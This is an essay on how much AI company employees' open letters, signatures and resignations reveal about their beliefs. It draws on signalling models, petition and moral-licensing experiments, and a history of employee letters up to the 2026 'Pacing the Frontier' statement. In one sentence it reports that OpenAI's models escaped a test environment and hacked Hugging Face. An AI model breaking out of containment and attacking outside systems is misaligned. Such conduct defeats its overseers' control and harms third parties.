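Since 99% of the worried employees don't resign, learning that someone has stayed lowers the estimated probability that they are worried by less than 0.2 percentage points. Not signing is somewhat more informative. *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann, 1995) also treats abstaining as something a policymaker can learn from.

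A letter can still be informative when employers approve of it, because their approval may also reassure worried employees who were afraid to sign. If 20% of employees were worried, and 90% of them signed along with 20% of the unworried, a signatory would have a 53% chance of being worried and a non-signatory only a 3% chance. Outsiders could then be more certain about the views of employees who didn't sign than of those who did.

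The best evidence also depends on the question. A journalist who wants one sincere witness should call someone who resigned. Signatures are more useful to a researcher who wants to know how common the worry is, because chance alone could easily have changed the 24 resignations to 19 or 29. If she knew that 30% of worried employees and 5% of unworried ones sign, she could calculate from 1,000 signatures that 20% of employees are worried, give or take a percentage point or so. But nobody knows those rates, and if she assumed that 2% of the unworried sign instead of 5%, she would wrongly conclude that 29% of employees are worried.

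Weak evidence can also add up. If the same person signed a second letter, and the same rates applied whether or not someone had signed the first, the chance that she is worried would rise to 90%, higher than for someone who resigned. But the rates probably wouldn't stay the same, because someone who signed the first letter to please friends will probably sign the second too.

### When many names pool what people know

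Many signatures might also be evidence about AI itself, if the signatories have each seen something different. *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests* (Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, 2020) tested this idea with 898 people, some in a laboratory and others online. A computer secretly chose either a gold jar, with 60 gold balls and 40 silver ones, or a silver jar, with 40 gold and 60 silver. Each "citizen" saw the colour of one ball and could then send a message asking a "policy maker" not to choose the silver jar. The policy maker saw only the number of messages before choosing.

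Reports from many people can together be strong evidence even when each person knows very little. One gold ball makes it 60% likely that the jar is gold. If 50 citizens drew independently and honestly reported 30 gold balls and 20 silver ones, the chance that the jar is gold would be 98%.

Whether citizens report honestly depends on what they stand to win. In the low-conflict version of the game, citizens and policy makers had similar preferences. In the high-conflict version, policy makers did better on average by choosing gold only if the chance that the jar was gold exceeded 77%, while citizens wanted them to choose gold if it exceeded 13%. Drawing a silver ball lowers that chance only from 50% to 40%, so a citizen who drew one still wanted the policy maker to choose gold. In theory, citizens should send the message whatever they drew, so policy makers should ignore it.

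People were more honest than that, but conflict made their messages less informative. Citizens who drew silver sent the message 12–15% of the time under low conflict and 35–40% of the time under high conflict. Messages became more informative again when citizens in groups of five could see one another's draws. A citizen who knows that her whole group drew silver has a much better reason to keep quiet than one who has seen only one silver ball.

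AI employees who write to a reluctant government are in a similar position. Suppose an engineer would want AI development slowed if the chance of catastrophe were at least 5%. A reassuring safety test lowers her estimate from 20% to 15%, so she still signs a letter calling for a slowdown. The government can learn from her signature that she wants a slowdown, but not what the test showed. A thousand such signatures would be good evidence that the signers are sincere but very poor evidence that they are right.

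More signatures don't necessarily solve the problem. Battaglini (2017), in *Public Protests and Policy Making*, showed that if each person's information is too imprecise, a policymaker can't learn from a petition however many informed people there are. Suppose the government would act only after seeing 1,000 signatures. An engineer's signature makes a difference only if 999 others sign. She reasons that if that many have signed, the evidence must be alarming enough to convince even a reluctant government, so she should sign even though her own results are reassuring. If everyone reasons this way, the government learns nothing from the signatures about anyone's results. Battaglini and his co-authors note that a government could avoid this by binding itself in advance to act at a certain number of signatures, since the petition would then work like an election.

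Some people will sign an open letter, or refuse to, regardless of the evidence. In Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993), a political leader learns from the size of a protest, but some extremists join whatever they know, and some apathetic people stay home even though they have useful information.

A small burden on signers can make a petition more informative. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2024), in *Informal Elections with Dispersed Information*, modelled protests and petitions in which taking part is more burdensome for some people than others. When signing carries no burden, people with alarming information and people with reassuring information may both sign. Those with alarming information are still keener, so a burden deters more of the others, and the number of signatures becomes informative. A modest career risk could do this for an employee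 letter. But if people would have signed only when they had alarming information anyway, a burden can only discourage some of them. Ekmekci and Lauermann also found that people who care too much about the outcome can lose credibility, because they will sign despite the burden, whatever they know.

This assumes that the signatories know different things. If all 50 citizens had looked at the same gold ball, their 50 messages would leave the chance at 60%. Engineers at the same company have often seen the same test results and read the same essays, so a thousand of their signatures may provide only as much evidence as a few dozen from people with independent information.

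### What colleagues learn from one another

Signatories' colleagues also read the list, and they may learn more from it than the government does. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's private view in public because of social pressure. If enough people do this, each can think she is alone in a view that most of them share. An engineer who worries about AI but hears only enthusiasm at lunch may keep quiet, and her silence adds to the pressure on the next engineer.

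Employees can also feel pressure to sign. At a company where everyone professes to fear AI, an employee who thinks the fear is overblown may keep that to himself and sign. The group chat after Coxon's post suggests that Anthropic employees were open about their worry. Colleagues there would learn less from a letter than employees would at a company where nobody talks about the subject.

The number of people who speak up can depend on a small difference in one person's willingness. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) with an imaginary crowd of 100 people who might riot. The same arithmetic works for a letter. Suppose one employee will sign unconditionally, another will sign after seeing one name, a third after seeing two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. All 100 sign. But if the employee who needed one name needs two instead,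 only the first employee signs.

An outsider would think that everyone in the first company supported the letter and that only one eccentric did in the second, although the two companies differ by just one employee out of 100. Organisers can reduce this risk by collecting names privately and publishing them only if enough people sign. In the second company, all 100 employees could agree to sign if enough others did, and everyone's condition would be met.

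Publishing the list also lets employees know what their colleagues know. If a manager privately told each member of a team that most of the team was worried, everyone would know it, but nobody would know that the others knew. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies and widely watched advertisements help people act together because they create common knowledge. Employees who read a published letter can see who signed and know that their colleagues can too.

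Seeing who else has signed matters if employees are considering something riskier than signing. Farrell and Rabin discuss two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, who each choose between hunting stag and hunting rabbits. If both hunt stag, each gets 9. If both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, she gets nothing and the other gets 8. Artemis should therefore hunt stag only if she is at least 87.5% sure that Calliope will. Two researchers who would like to refuse an order to build a model that is harder to monitor face the same choice if refusing alone would end their careers. Each may be willing to refuse but still comply because she is only 70% sure that the other will refuse. Seeing each other's names under a public objection to such models could make them sure enough to refuse.

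The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that talk would help the hunters. Artemis gains if Calliope hunts stag even when Artemis is hunting rabbits, so she would promise to hunt stag either way. Similarly, a researcher who intends to comply might be glad if a colleague refused. Farrell and Rabin recognized that this was a strong argument but suspected that talking would still help the hunters a lot.

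### Softer wording, more names

The people who draft a letter choose how much each signature reveals. Suppose the organisers in the invented industry of 10,000 consider three texts. The strong one says AI is likely to kill everyone and demands an immediate halt. The medium one is the letter from the earlier example, before any employer approved it. The soft one asks the government to prepare in case a slowdown is needed.

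| Text | Worried people who sign | Unworried people who sign | Total signatures | Chance that a signatory is worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 8 | 108 | 93% |
| Medium | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 60% |
| Soft | 1,600 | 4,000 | 5,600 | 29% |

The soft text gets more than 50 times as many signatures as the strong one, but a signature on it barely raises the estimate above the original 20%. One reason is that unworried employees can sign the soft text honestly, while a dislike of lying kept many of them from signing the strong one. The July 2026 letter uses this kind of soft wording.

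A soft letter can still be strong evidence of support for what it asks for. If 5,600 of 10,000 employees ask the government to prepare for a slowdown, a legislator learns that a law requiring this would have broad support inside the industry, including among people who aren't worried about a catastrophe. That support may matter more to her than how frightened each signer is. But it would be wrong to report that all 5,600 signers fear a catastrophe.

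The strong text may not get even its 108 signatures, because many employees who would sign in a crowd won't sign with only 107 others. With soft wording, the organisers can recover some of the lost information by letting signers add a sentence of their own, as John Schulman did in July. An unworried employee who happily signs the shared text would have to lie to add that he expects a catastrophe.

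## Experiments: whether small acts lead to larger ones, and whether audiences trust those who pay

Signing a letter could reveal or disguise Beth, Carl and Dana's opinions about AI, but not change them. With real people, signing may also affect what they do next. An engineer who signs a warning might feel that she has done her part, and stay in a job she would otherwise have left. Or she might start to see herself as someone who acts on her fears, and find it harder to refuse the next request. Psychologists have tested both possibilities since the 1960s, mostly on people deciding about small favours and gifts.

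People who organise letters hope for consistency, the tendency to follow one act with others like it. Lee and Hsieh (2013), in *Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?*, explain it through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs clash. In their example, a smoker who knows that smoking is bad for him can either quit or persuade himself that only heavy smoking does damage. Similarly, an engineer who has signed a warning about the technology she builds can either do more about the danger or decide that it is smaller than the letter said, so a desire for consistency won't necessarily make her act.

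Moral licensing is the opposite tendency, in which people behave worse after behaving well because they feel they have done enough. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, credit Benoît Monin and Dale Miller with making the idea prominent in 2001. In Monin and Miller's experiments, people who had the chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were later more likely to discriminate in a hypothetical hiring decision. Jung, Dai and Albarracin (2023) cite licensing as one reason liking a group's page may replace offline contributions to it.

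Psychologists have two explanations for licensing. One is that a good deed earns a person moral credit, which she later uses to excuse something she knows is wrong. A signatory of this kind would keep building a model she considers reckless and feel that signing the letter had made up for it. The other is that the good deed changes how she sees the later act. She has shown that she is conscientious, so she sees building the model as something a conscientious person might do.

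### Small requests before large ones

*Compliance without pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) gave the foot-in-the-door technique its name. A caller asked housewives in Palo Alto, California, a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later he called again and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house listing every household product, with freedom to look through the cupboards. Of the 36 women he had first approached about soap, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of another 36 who heard only the large request. Freedman and Fraser kept women who had refused the soap questions in the first group, so that group wasn't selected for helpfulness.

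Their second experiment is closer to an open letter because some of the small requests were petitions. Experimenters went door to door asking people to sign a petition or display a small sign, either about safe driving or about keeping California beautiful. About two weeks later, a different person asked the same households to put a very large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign in the front garden.

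| First request | Households | Share that agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 17% |
| Petition on safe driving | 23 | 48% |
| Petition on keeping California beautiful | 19 | 47% |
| Small sign on keeping California beautiful | 21 | 48% |
| Small sign on safe driving | 25 | 76% |

Even a petition on another subject nearly tripled the share that agreed to the sign. The groups were small, and Freedman and Fraser recorded only whether people agreed, not whether they would have kept the sign up for a month. But a wish to please the experimenter can't easily explain the increase, since a stranger made the second request.

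An open letter usually lacks this second request. Signatories who never hear from the organisers again would have to decide on their own to refuse a project or resign. To use the technique, organisers would need to go back to signatories with a harder request, such as briefing a legislator.

### Signing a petition, then giving money

Lee and Hsieh asked people for a charitable donation shortly after inviting most of them to sign a petition. After the July 2012 shooting at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, the White House petition site carried one petition for a ban on assault rifles and another against it. Lee and Hsieh recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do short tasks for money, and analysed the answers of 759 of them. Everyone read the petition that matched their view, but only about two thirds were invited to sign it. All of them had a one-in-ten chance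 of winning $5 and could promise any part of it to charity. Half could give to a campaign group on their side of the gun debate, and the others to an unrelated education charity.

Among people who could give to the campaign group, 63% of signers promised a donation, compared with 46% of people who had not been invited to sign and 42% of those who had declined. Signers who gave didn't give significantly more than other givers, averaging $1.91 compared with $1.68 for uninvited givers. Lee and Hsieh also found no licensing, since signers were as likely as uninvited people to give to the education charity and gave about as much. People who had declined to sign gave that charity more, perhaps to make up for declining.

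The figure of 63% partly reflects who chose to sign. People who are keen on the cause are more likely to sign and probably give more, and although Lee and Hsieh adjusted for past giving and strength of opinion, they may have missed other differences. A stricter test compares everyone invited to sign, including those who refused, with everyone who was not invited, because chance alone decided who got an invitation. In the group that could give to the campaign, 147 of the 266 people with an invitation gave something, or 55%, compared with 46% of the 114 without one. If the invitation had no effect, chance would still produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. The average donation across both charities, which was $1.25 with an invitation and $0.98 without, is firmer evidence of an effect.

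An organiser deciding whether to circulate a letter needs to know how signing changes people, so she has to separate that effect from the keenness signers already had. An outsider who only wants to predict which employees will do more later can use the raw figures. In this experiment signers gave more often than refusers, and that would help him even if signing had changed nobody.

The second act was also nearly free, since a participant who promised all of a possible $5 was giving up 50 cents on average. When Lee and Hsieh asked about ten kinds of civic action, signing raised people's intentions only to sign more petitions and to write to the government, which they considered the two least demanding. It did not change intentions to protest or volunteer. Ana lost $110,000 by resigning early, and predicting a choice like hers from either result would be rash.

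An experiment in Singapore had the opposite result. According to NTU Singapore's *Signing online petitions dampens donations*, participants could give some of a S$10 payment to their favourite cause, and those who signed an online petition were half as likely to donate as those who didn't sign. The researchers suggested that charities ask people to donate first and tell their friends about it afterwards.

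Part of the disagreement may come from whether other people can see the first act. The marketing researchers Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza compared public and private token support, meaning small, easy acts for a cause, in *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014). Shortly before Canada's Remembrance Day, an experimenter gave some passers-by on a university campus a free poppy to pin to their coats, gave others a poppy in an envelope, and gave the rest nothing. Further on, somebody asked them all to donate to war veterans. People with a poppy in an envelope gave the most, although the average gift was under a dollar in every group. Across several experiments, which also used petitions and Facebook groups, people helped more after private than public support.

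Kristofferson and his co-authors explain this by two motives. People who give token support publicly satisfy their wish to look good and so have less reason to do anything else, while those who give it privately can't impress anyone and turn their attention to their own values. The difference also depended on how connected people already felt to the cause.

Organisers of employee letters may therefore face a trade-off. Publishing the names is useful, but it also gives signatories the public credit that seemed to discourage further help. An anonymous letter from verified employees is closer to the poppy in the envelope. Still, strangers who see someone wearing a poppy will never find out whether he donated, while a journalist can check two years later what a named AI researcher has done since signing.

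### What happened when researchers repeated the licensing experiments

Moral licensing became a popular idea on weak evidence. In *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015), Blanken and colleagues combined earlier studies and estimated an effect of 0.31. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals typically vary; psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Published studies had larger effects than unpublished ones, so journals may have preferred positive results. Ferguson and colleagues add that the analysis included only studies in which researchers had predicted licensing. When Kuper and Bott corrected the same data for publication bias in 2019, they concluded that the true effect was probably much smaller and might be zero.

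Attempts to repeat well-known experiments were discouraging too. One study had found that people who wrote about their own good traits later gave less to charity. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* describes three replications, with 105, 150 and 940 participants, none of which found this effect. A replication of Monin and Miller's study in many laboratories did find an effect, but its size was 0.15, down from 0.87 in the original.

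*Moral Licensing*, a conference presentation by Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), reports the broadest check. They drew studies at random from 53 papers and repeated them online with two and a half times as many participants. Nearly three quarters of the 25 original findings had shown licensing. In the repeats, two showed licensing (one only marginally), five showed consistency, and 18 showed neither. Most of the original studies were far too small. If the true effects were the size found in the repeats, the typical original study had only an 11% chance of detecting one.

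Two recent meta-analyses suggest that licensing may still happen in some circumstances. Ferguson and colleagues combined 217 results from 31,242 people who had first done, remembered or imagined something good. Licensing appeared reliably only when researchers measured bad behaviour afterwards, such as cheating, with an effect of 0.25. Consistency appeared reliably only in foot-in-the-door studies that used requests for help, with an effect of 0.44. By a standard conversion, an effect of 0.25 would raise the share of people who cheat from 20% to about 28%, and an effect of 0.44 would raise the share who agree to help from 20% to about 36%.

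It isn't obvious which result applies to a signatory who keeps her job. If a legislator's office calls to ask for her help, her situation resembles a foot-in-the-door study, and having signed should make her more likely to agree. If she thinks her daily work is harmful, staying resembles cheating, and having signed might make staying easier. If she sees resigning as an admirable sacrifice that nobody has asked her to make, neither result applies.

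The other analysis, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), covers 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and supports the idea that an audience matters. After correction for publication bias, the licensing effect was 0.51 when other people observed the participants and -0.01 when nobody did. This is moderate evidence that licensing occurs when people are observed and doesn't when they are unobserved, since the data were about nine times as likely under each of these conclusions as under its opposite. The need for an audience would explain why so many online replications failed, including most of those by Donnelly and colleagues, since nobody observes people filling in a survey at home.

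Critics of employee letters could use this finding, because a published letter has a large audience. But the experiments don't test how people behave over months among colleagues who know what they signed. Jung and colleagues note that online supporters of a cause often have loose ties to each other and feel little accountability to the group. Researchers who work together every day are in a very different position, because their colleagues may object if they act against a letter they signed.

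Whether the first act requires a sacrifice may also matter. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Gneezy and co-authors in which good deeds that required no sacrifice led to licensing, while those that did led to consistency. If that held for AI employees, signing a letter the chief executive had already endorsed would make them less likely to act again, while signing one he had condemned would make them more likely to. However, Donnelly and colleagues warn that nobody understands well when each pattern occurs, and they mention several other explanations.

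The experiments give little support to the fear that signing a letter uses up a person's willingness to act, and somewhat more to the hope that signatories will agree to a modest further request. To test the critics' claim directly, a researcher would have to invite a random half of an AI company's employees to sign a letter, then count resignations in both halves. Resignations are so rare that even a letter that doubled them might have no detectable effect. In a company of 5,000 people where one in 500 would otherwise resign over AI in a year, the expected numbers would be ten resignations in the invited half and five in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

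### Believing people who act on what they say

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2009 that people who learn from others risk being misled by those who profess what they don't believe. They protect themselves, he argued, by watching for credibility-enhancing displays, which are acts a person would be unlikely to perform without holding the belief they profess. A man who says a blue mushroom is safe to eat may be lying, but if he eats one himself, he must at least believe what he says. Henrich used the idea to explain how religions spread, since martyrs and celibate priests make the faith more believable to those who watch them.

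A man who eats a mushroom to show that it is safe sacrifices nothing if he is right, because he gets a meal. Eating it would be a sacrifice only for someone who thought it was poisonous, which is the same condition that Számadó and colleagues put on honest signals. If the man is still healthy the next day, onlookers also have evidence that the mushroom is safe, whereas a researcher's resignation leaves the danger of AI as uncertain as before.

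Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues tested Henrich's idea in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018). They studied a campaign in 58 American towns, with 1.4 million residents in total, where local organisers encouraged their neighbours to install solar panels. Organisers who had installed panels through the campaign themselves recruited 62.8% more households than those who hadn't.

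Enthusiastic organisers may have been both more likely to buy panels and better at selling them, so the town figures can't prove that owning panels made organisers more persuasive. Kraft-Todd and colleagues therefore ran three further experiments with 1,805 people, randomly assigning each to read about an organiser who had installed panels or one who hadn't. Participants were again more inclined to follow the organiser with panels, apparently because they thought he really believed in them. Critics want to draw the same inference from a sacrifice, but here it required no obvious sacrifice, since an organiser who buys panels may save money on electricity.

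In *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (2016), Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber had Americans read online about a climate researcher who recommended saving energy. Those who read versions in which he used a lot of energy himself found him less credible and were less willing to cut their own use.

In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019), the same researchers found that a speaker's large footprint also reduced support for the public policies he recommended, even though a policy's effect on emissions doesn't depend on the speaker's own footprint. Employees who sign letters to governments could face the same problem. A signatory can correctly point out that she asked for a law and never told anyone to quit, but part of the audience may discount the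 law because she still works at the company.

Speakers in that study recovered much of their credibility if they had once used a lot of energy and then cut down. An employee who resigns after years of building AI has made a similar change, so audiences might find her credible despite her earlier work.

A researcher's energy use changed what readers were prepared to do about climate change, though it is poor evidence about the climate. Readers may have reasoned that someone who understood the problem would behave differently, or they may have wanted an excuse to ignore unwelcome advice. In either case, an audience that reacts this way lets its doubts about the researcher's sincerity affect its judgement of whether he is correct.

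### Why people dislike hypocrites

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand proposed that people dislike hypocrites because their condemnation of a wrong leads listeners to assume, falsely, that they don't commit it themselves. In one of their experiments, condemning an act did more to convince people of the speaker's good conduct than a direct statement that he behaved well. Participants also judged a hypocrite more harshly than someone who simply lied about his own behaviour.

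If people resent hypocrites for giving a false impression, they should be more lenient when the speaker corrects it. Consistent with this, participants didn't think badly of speakers who condemned something but admitted to doing it themselves. They were not as lenient with speakers who admitted only to an unrelated wrong.

An AI employee who signs a warning as an employee discloses her connection to the technology, so by this account she should avoid most of the dislike that hypocrites attract. She would risk more of it if she let readers assume that she worked only on safety when she actually worked on making models more capable. She might also lose sympathy by keeping quiet about $20 million in shares.

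Jordan and colleagues measured how people judge a speaker's morals, though, and a frank speaker can still be unconvincing. Someone who says "I think this may kill us all, and I build it" isn't hiding anything. A listener may like her for her honesty and still suspect that she doesn't quite believe it may kill us all.

### Would the same hold for AI employees?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether resigning or giving up pay makes AI employees more believable, and experiments on whistleblowers who forfeited money seem equally hard to find. The argument over Coxon's forgone shares suggests that real audiences do care about such sacrifices. But his case differs in an important way from the experiments on solar panels and energy use, where the speaker either did or didn't do what he was urging others to do.

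Resigning matches only some messages in this way. If an employee says that nobody should build advanced AI, leaving her job is like putting solar panels on her own roof. If she says that governments should prepare the means to slow AI down, the matching act would be to help them prepare. Resigning might still impress people who want to know how frightened she is, but it wouldn't set an example for them to follow.

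All of these studies also measure what audiences think, and audiences can be fooled, as newspaper readers might be by Carl's $5 million. An experiment could show that a larger reported sacrifice makes a warning more persuasive without showing that people who sacrifice more are more sincere. To test sincerity, researchers would need to compare private records of employees' beliefs, such as confidential surveys or old private messages, with what those employees later gave up.

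The experiment on audiences would be easy to run. Researchers could show several thousand people the same warning from an AI researcher, telling some that she signed a letter, others that she spoke out under her own name, and others that she resigned and lost $100,000 in unvested shares. A fourth version could add to the resignation that she kept $10 million in vested shares, to test whether people respond to the amount she lost or to its share of her wealth. Asking people separately whether she is sincere and whether AI is dangerous would show how far they treat her sacrifice as evidence that her belief is true.

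## Employee letters: what signing cost and what signatories did next

The history of letters by AI company employees includes how employers reacted and what some signatories did afterwards. We can't use it to determine whether signing changes people, because the signatories weren't chosen at random.

### Project Maven, 2018

In the spring of 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. They also wanted a written policy that Google would never build warfare technology. The signatories made up just under 5% of the roughly 85,000 employees at Google's parent company. People inside the company could see the names, but newspapers printed the letter without them.

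Google's managers defended the work as non-offensive. About a dozen employees resigned over the contract, according to press reports that May. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

If the dozen employees who resigned had all signed the letter, about one signatory in 330 quit. That share is small, but the others waited only a few weeks to get much of what they wanted. Some of them may have been ready to quit if Google had renewed the contract, but outsiders can't distinguish them from those who would have stayed regardless.

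Google reversed its concession in February 2025, when it dropped the weapons ban from its principles. In April 2026 it announced a classified contract with the Pentagon, as the newsletter HR NEWS recounted. Anyone who signed in 2018 and still works at Google has had to decide again whether to stay, probably while holding far more valuable shares.

### The threat to move to Microsoft, 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and then resigned. Microsoft had promised a job to any employee who wanted to join.

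The signatories also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee who cared only about money had good reason to sign, and so did one who admired Altman or thought the board had behaved badly. A signature is therefore weak evidence of why a particular person signed. The few dozen who didn't sign are more interesting, because they went against nearly all their colleagues, their probable future boss and their own financial interest.

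Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave more believable, because they could do so without losing their income. For the same reason, it made a signature weaker evidence that the signer was acting on principle. That matters to someone trying to learn what the staff believe, but not to a board that only wants to know whether they will walk out.

The board gave in within two days, so nobody had to carry out the threat. Business Insider later reported that some employees had felt pressure to sign and did not much want to work at Microsoft. The share sale went ahead. Mira Murati, whose name came first on the letter, left the following year and founded Thinking Machines, where John Schulman now works. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter against the board, also left to found a company. Two others near the top of the list, Mark Chen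 and Wojciech Zaremba, signed the statement of July 2026.

### Two letters from 2024

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn* in June 2024. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, according to the New York Post (2024). The signatories asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risk, to let staff report dangers anonymously to regulators and the public, and not to retaliate against people who spoke out. In return, they accepted that employees should keep trade secrets.

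The Hill reported that six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names. All five named signatories from OpenAI had already left the company, and the current employees who signed did so anonymously. The scandal over OpenAI's exit papers had broken only weeks earlier, and they evidently thought the company might punish them. Staying anonymous protected them from most of that risk, but it also means nobody can check whether they later acted in line with what they signed.

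OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record. It had already told former employees that it would not enforce their non-disparagement agreements, which removed much of their financial risk.

The named signatories have followed through fairly well. William Saunders testified to a US Senate subcommittee that September. In 2025 he, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and Carroll Wainwright joined other former employees in a court brief opposing OpenAI's plan to end its non-profit parent's control.

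A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from 28 July 2026 includes a William Saunders and a Daniel M Ziegler, both at Anthropic. If they are the men who signed *A Right to Warn* in 2024, two of that letter's signatories have since joined an AI company. This would not contradict the letter, which asked for the freedom to criticise and contained no promise to stop building AI.

In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in support of the bill SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and would have protected whistleblowers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill later that month.

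OpenAI employees who signed this letter publicly contradicted their company about a specific law that the governor could have enacted within weeks. They also asked for rules that might slow their employer and reduce the value of their shares. An unworried employee who only wanted to look conscientious had less reason to take that risk, so these signatures are better evidence of belief than their number suggests. Signing was easier for Anthropic employees. Nobody at any of the companies appears to have lost a job over it, although quieter penalties, such as a missed promotion, would rarely become public.

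### The Pentagon letter, 2026

In early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter to try to keep their companies from undercutting Anthropic. Anthropic had rejected the Pentagon's terms, and both Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take its place, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signatories thought officials were trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the other would give in. They wrote that this could only work if employees didn't know where the others stood.

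The signatories were describing the stag hunt from Farrell and Rabin's paper, in which each hunter needs to be nearly sure that the other will also hunt the stag. A Google engineer who would refuse military work if OpenAI's engineers also refused learns something useful from seeing their names. The main audience was therefore other employees and the two companies' managers, who needed to know how many people might refuse more than how deeply each signatory felt.

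Google announced its classified Pentagon contract in April. The signatories had objected to domestic mass surveillance and to killing without human oversight. Google could in principle do other military work, so the contract alone doesn't prove that the company ignored their letter. Sofia Liguori, then a research engineer at Google DeepMind, told The Intercept that people in the lab broadly agreed on those two limits but debated military work in general much more.

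Liguori used sick leave and holiday to stop working in response to the contract, according to HR NEWS. She later said she and her colleagues should have gone on strike. This suggests that opposition at Google didn't lead large numbers of employees to refuse to work, though she was one organiser at one office and may not have signed this letter.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared about a week later. The Decoder reported that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it.

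The copy of the list from the day of publication has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By early August there were 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Mowshowitz reproduced a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the number of signatures from each company on the first evening with the number of people who listed that company as their employer on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
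|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough, partly because people don't always update LinkedIn when they change jobs. The headcount of 10,219 is also far too low for the whole of Google, so it seems to cover only DeepMind. But the signatories include people elsewhere at Google, such as a security chief in its cloud business. The true share is therefore lower than 1.9% for either DeepMind alone or Google as a whole.

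Anthropic's employees signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's, possibly because they are more worried about AI. Anthropic has long attracted people who fear it. But its chief executive and several co-founders also signed, which made signing easier for everyone below them. Either explanation would fit the higher rate, and the count can't distinguish between them. About nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed by that evening, though some had probably not yet seen the letter.

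The signatories' employers responded differently to the request. OpenAI and Anthropic quickly supported it, but Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, according to the CNN report *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). The 62 signatories from Meta therefore had less assurance than those from Anthropic that their managers would approve. Since approval gives unworried employees a reason to sign, a Meta signature is probably somewhat better evidence of worry than an Anthropic one. But Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, which may have reassured his staff.

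Nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories were anonymous, although the letter was mild. Many of them probably signed before they knew their employers would support it. They may also have worried about future employers, or about attention from strangers online.

A senior employee's signature might sway the government and lose the signatory money, as in the earlier example of an executive with $100 million in shares. The signatures of Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, are therefore better evidence than an engineer's that the signatory wants the government to have the means to slow AI development. However, Amodei and Pachocki might also hope to help design the rules, or to hold back competitors who would otherwise overtake them.

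According to the letter, competitive pressure on every company and country has kept its signatories from slowing down on their own. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his name that no actor was willing to stop alone and that survival depended on coordination. This makes it hard for signatories to fall short of the letter, because they can always say they are waiting for governments to act.

### What the signatories meant

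Only 70 of the 1,134 signatories, about 6%, had added a public comment in the July copy. These comments reveal much more than the signatures do. Micah Carroll, who works on dangerous behaviour by AI models at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. The Decoder noted that his colleague Joshua Achiam didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Dean Ball, another colleague, said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for it would be negligent.

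All three signed the same text, but they were not equally frightened, and not all of them wanted AI to slow down now. A reader who knew only that they had signed might miss both differences. The opening sentence of Gold's article got the second wrong, saying that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development. The risk of this kind of misreading had kept Noah Smith from signing a different letter that month.

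In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, asked early signatories why they had signed and published the answers in *Why They're Worried* (2023). Relatively few thought that AI was about to threaten humanity's survival. Many were more concerned about the speed of commercial competition, and many didn't expect a pause but wanted to alert the public and governments.

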